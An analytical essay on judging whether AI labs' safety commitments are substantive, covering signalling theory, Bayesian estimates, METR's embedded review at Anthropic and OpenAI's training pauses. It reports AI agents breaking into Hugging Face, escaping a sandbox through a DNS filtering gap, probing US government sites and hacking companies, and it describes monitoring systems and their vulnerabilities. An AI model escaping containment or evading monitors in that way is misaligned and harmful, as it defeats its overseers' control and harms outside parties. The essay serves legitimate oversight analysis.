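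Companies can also let an outside organisation describe how safe they are. In October Anthropic gave six staff from METR, the testing organisation, access to its offices, hardware and internal tools. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can insist on removing information in categories it defines, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

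## Telling substantive safety work from rhetoric

Outsiders will learn more by asking whether a bad safety finding would have led the company to delay the release, add safeguards or give the model to fewer people than by trying to judge its leaders' motives. Nobody can observe those motives directly, even with access to internal documents, which METR's staff have at Anthropic. It is still unclear whether OpenAI's executives meant to provide the compute they pledged, or how far Anthropic's warning about Mythos was publicity.

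A company should be able to name a test result that would have delayed the launch, and show that it set that threshold before running the tests. The schedule should have left time to act on such a result. The best evidence of whether tests affect launch decisions is how the company responded to its last bad result. A launch after good results proves very little, because a company that ignored its tests would have launched too.

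Whether safety work is substantive doesn't depend on the company's motive. A company that delays a dangerous model because it fears lawsuits protects the public as much as one that delays out of conscience. But motive helps predict what a company will do later, since the first company may stop delaying if the law changes. Before a hard case arises, outsiders can only infer a company's priorities from the commitments it makes and what it gives up to keep them.

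### When a commitment is informative

Economists call a costly act a signal if it reveals something that others can't observe directly. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, a degree can tell employers who is able even if the studies were useless, provided that able people find studying easier. A safety commitment works in the same way when

cost to a company that means it < benefit of being believed < cost to a company that doesn't

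A safety commitment helps the public identify careful companies only if companies that mean it are willing to make it and careless ones are not. If careless companies make it too, the public learns nothing. A $50 million advertising campaign about safety, for example, doesn't reveal which kind of company paid for it, because it costs a careful company as much as a careless one.

Suppose a company gains 10 points, through easier hiring, friendlier regulators and more trusting customers, if people believe its promise to pause when its safeguards aren't ready. There is a 50% chance that it will have to pause, which would lose it 30 points of business. A careless company therefore expects to lose 15 points by making the promise, which is more than it gains. A careful company would lose the same business but avoid a danger it counts as a 22-point loss. Its net loss from pausing is 8 points, so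 it expects to lose only 4 by making the promise. Since only the careful company comes out ahead, only it makes the promise, and people are right to believe it.

Now suppose the company can rewrite the promise at any time but loses 4 points to bad publicity if it does. The careless company plans to rewrite the promise if it ever has to pause, so its expected loss falls from 15 points to 2. It therefore makes the promise to gain the 10 points, and the public can no longer tell the two companies apart. The company also gets the benefit first, because staff and investors join years before anyone tests the promise. Anthropic could also rewrite its 2023 commitment to pause at any time, which limited what outsiders could learn from it even if everyone at the company meant it.

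In this example, the careless company would still make the promise unless the penalty for rewriting it were more than 20 points. Embarrassment might be a large enough penalty if the promise is famous, but a company could deliberately make rewriting harder by giving an outside body the power to refuse changes, putting the promise in a contract, or accepting a long notice period during which the old rule still applies.

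### How much should a promise change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The percentages in this example are invented. Suppose that out of 200 companies, 100 mean what they say about safety and 100 don't. An outsider who knows nothing else about a company should put the chance that it means what it says at 50%.

Suppose an outsider is judging companies from two groups of equal size, one sincere about safety and the other not. If 90 of the sincere companies and 80 of the others make a safety pledge, 90 of the 170 companies with pledges are sincere. That is 53%, so a pledge should hardly change the outsider's initial estimate of 50%. If 40 of the sincere companies and 5 of the others delay a valuable model at real cost, 40 of those 45 companies are sincere, or 89%.

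| What the company does | Companies that mean it | Companies that don't | Chance that it means it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Makes a pledge** | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| **Makes no pledge** | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| **Accepts a costly delay** | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| **Accepts no costly delay** | 60% | 95% | 39% |

When nearly everyone makes a pledge, refusing to make one is stronger evidence than making one. A costly delay would also move a sceptic who is 10% confident that a company's safety work is substantive to 47%, whereas a pledge would move them only to 11%. Further pledges add little evidence if the same companies make all of them.

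The result depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of careless companies would delay. If a company had other reasons to delay, such as a shortage of chips or a recent accident, that share would be higher. At 20%, the outsider's belief would rise to 67% instead of 89%.

### Six tests, and how to game them

Nobody knows the true percentages for real companies, but outsiders can check for features that make a commitment hard to fake, and for the ways companies fake those features anyway.

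The first feature of substantive safety work is that the company stated its commitment in advance. Anthropic said in April that it would not release models as capable as Mythos Preview until it had stronger safeguards, so it could not invent the condition afterwards to suit the launch. A company can game this by naming a condition it already expects to meet, or by editing the rule shortly before it applies. Critics should therefore compare the dates of the rule, its revisions and the test results.

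A commitment should also be specific enough that a company could fail to meet it. A promise to "release responsibly" is too vague to break. But a company can also set a precise limit so lenient that any model will pass, as xAI nearly did with its rule that a model must lie less than half the time. It can also describe a borderline result as a clear one. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. The private version described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

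Safety work needs staff, computing power and time. OpenAI's superalignment pledge shows that a company can promise a large share of its compute to safety without giving anyone a way to calculate that share. A company can also count product work as safety work, and catching this requires access to internal accounts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This leaves open whether Anthropic spends enough on safety, and isn't evidence that it spends too little.

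Safety work is substantive only if the people who do it can stop a launch or persuade someone who can. Past delays are the best evidence that they can. A company can fake this evidence by delaying a model that was late anyway or that few customers wanted, and presenting the delay as a sacrifice. It can also hold back the public release while its own staff use the model freely.

Outsiders should be able to check the work, but the company often chooses the evaluators and what they can see. It may then use their name to suggest more scrutiny than there was. METR has tried to prevent this. The forum post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* stressed that METR had not "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. METR did its early work with the labs under confidentiality agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation needed, and nobody formally expected the work to inform deployment decisions. If a lab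 had announced "METR tested our model", the statement would have misled most readers even though it was true.

Finally, the company should disclose findings that embarrass it. A company can most easily fake this by disclosing an old fault that it has already fixed, or a danger that makes the product sound impressive. It might also disclose something that a newspaper was about to publish. The most convincing disclosures concern a fault that nobody else was likely to find, in a product that the company is still selling.

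### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026, about a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced its first pause, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its newest model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many other jobs stayed paused until the company could move them to more secure systems, and that it moved safety and alignment work first.

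OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine what the model did with its tools. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

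Anthropic did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the company's explanation that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. A company with better safeguards would need fewer pauses, so not pausing is weak evidence of carelessness. But Claude has also hacked outsiders, which is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's guardrails were as good as it suggested.

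The second pause followed the agent's escape to an outside chatbot on 20 September. The agent was training on search tasks, and its internet traffic should have gone to an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numeric ones. OpenAI stopped that run. It later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the gap was closed and run more attack tests, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports.

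Training resumed on 1 October with the live internet blocked. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, counting from the escape. But the wider halt seems to have begun five days after the escape, so it may have lasted only about six days.

OpenAI announced that halt hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents did unexpected things while searching federal websites, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one incident, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently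 belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the separate escape on 20 September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) points out, and the company stopped real work. Both facts count against the suspicion that OpenAI announced the pause to get a better headline. No American regulator seemed about to force the company to stop, since President Trump had just said that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

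Still, a company that cared only about business might also have paused. Lawmakers were pressing the labs to slow down, and another escape could have led to lawsuits or lost customers. A pause after an accident is therefore closer to the 67% example than to the 89% one.

The September escape also tested the August procedures. Staff took two and a half hours to stop the job, so if the 30-minute rule covered this run, they missed the deadline by about two hours. According to TechSpot's headline, the "kill switch failed", which suggests a technical fault more than reluctance to stop. If the rule had been vaguer, nobody could have said whether OpenAI missed a deadline.

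According to Bot Mutiny, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored its internal agents up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected working systems, but METR has not verified this.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case starts with the claim that a system is safe for a particular use, breaks it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each. It also lists its assumptions, so that other people know what would prove it wrong.

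OpenAI's report on the September escape is a good example of why this helps. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", the company wrote, in a passage that IANS quotes, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The argument also needs a third assumption, which the quoted passage doesn't mention, that staff can stop a run before it does harm:

| Assumption | What happened on 20 September |
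|---|---|
| **The agent can't reach the live internet** | It did, through a gap in the filter |
| **Monitoring will notice if it does** | It noticed within 15 minutes |
| **Staff can stop the run in time** | They took two and a half hours, though nobody has reported serious harm |

Because OpenAI had put its argument in writing, its case for continuing no longer held once the first assumption had failed, and it needed to repair the argument or make a new one. Without a written argument, it could have said that no harm was done and carried on. Good test results alone don't create this requirement, because nobody has said which result the decision depends on.

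Writing the argument down also makes it easier to notice when two safeguards might fail together. Suppose that the filter fails in one run out of 100 and that monitoring misses one escape in 10. The chance of an unnoticed escape is then 1 in 1,000, but only if the two failures are unrelated. A model clever enough to find the gap might also be better at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor missed half of such escapes, the chance would be 1 in 200. (These numbers are invented too.)

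A safety case can become paperwork when the people writing it are sure of the conclusion before they start. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who produced it had missed the danger because they widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

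AI companies are open to the same mistake. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and did not think it "adequately supports its conclusion". The model scored near the maximum on most tests of how well it could work alone, so those tests could no longer show the limit of its abilities. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The company claimed that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and concluded from this that the risk was very low in every field of research.

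That conclusion may well have been right. But a weak argument can have a true conclusion, so the absence of a catastrophe afterwards doesn't show that the argument was good. A better test is whether anyone independent has ever rejected one of a company's safety cases, and whether the company then stopped the deployment.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR could criticise the February report because Anthropic had shown it private material. The terms of such reviews have varied widely. For a review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, the company could veto publication or redact anything it liked, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers could see the full review only because the company chose not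 to use those powers.

The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 was a clear improvement. It placed six METR staff inside the company, and Anthropic has no veto over what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the team's access as "employee-like", and the company encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

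Anthropic can still require redactions in set categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, as Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

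The most informative result so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, but did not try those models themselves. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

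METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, including some that Anthropic might not have chosen. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

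The heavy redactions may not show how the October terms will work. Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from both November documents, which is much broader than the narrow categories in the October terms. The work had also begun two months before Anthropic announced those terms. If a later assessment under the new terms has just as much of its evidence redacted, that will be a much worse sign.

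METR does not object to every redaction. METR (2026) earlier reviewed five redactions in a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work. It thought that publishing the redacted material would have harmed the company without telling the public much more about the risk. This makes its dissatisfaction in November more credible. METR also takes no payment for these assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though the companies let it use their models for free.

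METR disclosed limits to its independence. It said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may judge it more gently without noticing. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including by protecting their funding, access and independence.

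### The tests applied

The next table applies the six tests to these three cases and to two earlier ones, Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's safety review of GPT-4o.

| | OpenAI's August pause | OpenAI's September pause | METR at Anthropic | Mythos restriction | GPT-4o review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated in advance** | No, it followed the break-in | Only the conditions for resuming | Yes, Anthropic published the terms | Yes, general release had to wait for safeguards | Yes, OpenAI's framework called for tests |
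| **Specific enough to fail** | Partly, with deadlines for future alerts | Partly, but OpenAI judged the repair | Yes on the veto, less so on redactions | Partly, but Anthropic judged the safeguards | Barely, since running the tests was enough |
| **Resourced** | Yes, two weeks of lost training | Yes, its most capable models stood idle | Yes, though the compute check was dropped | Yes, up to $100 million in credits | No, one week for catastrophic risks |
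| **Able to stop a launch** | Stopped training, effect on launches unclear | Stopped training, effect on launches unclear | No, METR can only publish | Yes, for nine weeks | Doubtful, given the early party invitations |
| **Checked by outsiders** | Partly, METR and Redwood had tested the older monitoring | No outside check of the repair reported | Yes, but with much of the evidence redacted | Yes, by the AI Security Institute | Partly, METR's report came 12 weeks after launch |
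| **Disclosed when embarrassing** | Partly, the break-in was already public | Yes, OpenAI reported the escape | Partly, METR can say what it had to leave out | Unclear, the warning also flattered the model | No, the schedule came from anonymous staff |

Ranking the companies by their number of good answers would be a mistake, because a review that can't delay anything isn't useful even if it was well funded and announced in advance. METR's access does badly on that test, but it gives outsiders evidence they can use to apply the other tests to Anthropic.

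### When safety also sells

A lot of safety work also makes a product more attractive. Training a chatbot not to invent medical advice protects patients and pleases the hospital that pays for the chatbot. This work is substantive because it changes what the company releases. But a company that cared only about sales would do it too, so it is weak evidence of what the company will do when safety and sales conflict. A higher safety score is even weaker evidence if it only reflects the model's greater general ability.

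Substantive safety work is easiest to identify in decisions where safety and commercial interest diverge. For example, a company interested only in sales would have made Claude Fable 5's hacking filters narrower. Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge, because keeping its research methods secret might slow a dangerous race but certainly protects the company's lead.

Anthropic could help separate these reasons by letting someone else see what it redacted. METR has proposed that companies could share sensitive information they can't publish with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. A second group of experts, bound to secrecy, could then check METR's conclusions. This would do little to help Anthropic's rivals, so the company would need a better reason to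 refuse than the one it has given.

### Sincere staff who lose the argument

Critics who accuse a company of safety-washing can insult employees who did their best. The staff who squeezed GPT-4o's tests into a week, for example, hadn't chosen the launch date. A fair critic identifies the decision and who made it, and doesn't treat everyone who worked on safety as part of a deception.

The sincerity of a company's safety staff shouldn't protect it from criticism, because their concern is evidence about its conduct only if their objections sometimes change a decision. The most useful record would show how often reviewers asked for a delay and how often they got one, but even that could mislead. Suppose reviewers at one lab ask for ten delays and get six, while reviewers at another ask for one and get it. The second lab looks better, but its reviewers may have learned not to ask. Interviews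 with former staff could help establish whether that happened, if their exit agreements let them speak.

### The cost of a false accusation

Critics can usually attack only what they can see. Suppose two labs each have ten serious incidents in a year, and one publishes eight while the other publishes one. Anyone who judges the labs by their published incidents will think the more open one is eight times as dangerous. If customers and legislators react accordingly, that lab's managers will have a good reason to publish fewer next year.

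This may already be happening. Much of the case against OpenAI and Anthropic comes from documents the companies published. By late September OpenAI had shared six other reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Condon, and had set up a framework for investigating and disclosing such incidents. xAI released Grok 4 with no safety report, so its critics had much less to quote.

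Companies that disclose safety problems can also be accused of marketing. When Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three companies, Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, asked in a headline, "Real worry or marketing?" That is a reasonable question about one announcement. But if critics treat silence as concealment and disclosure as advertising, they will accuse honest and dishonest companies equally often, and their accusations, like those in the Bayesian example, would provide no evidence of which companies are dishonest.

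Companies that disclose their failures shouldn't be immune from criticism, or they would admit small failures to avoid criticism for large ones. Critics can judge the disclosure and the failure separately. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting the September escape and criticism for taking so long to stop the job. Critics could ask every lab the same questions and count a refusal to answer against it, so that a company couldn't improve its reputation by saying less.

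Even then, companies could avoid embarrassment by not looking for problems. METR has acknowledged that disclosure rules might encourage this, since a developer can't report a danger it hasn't discovered. Lawmakers could make this harder by requiring tests as well as reports, and by letting an outside evaluator choose some of the tests.
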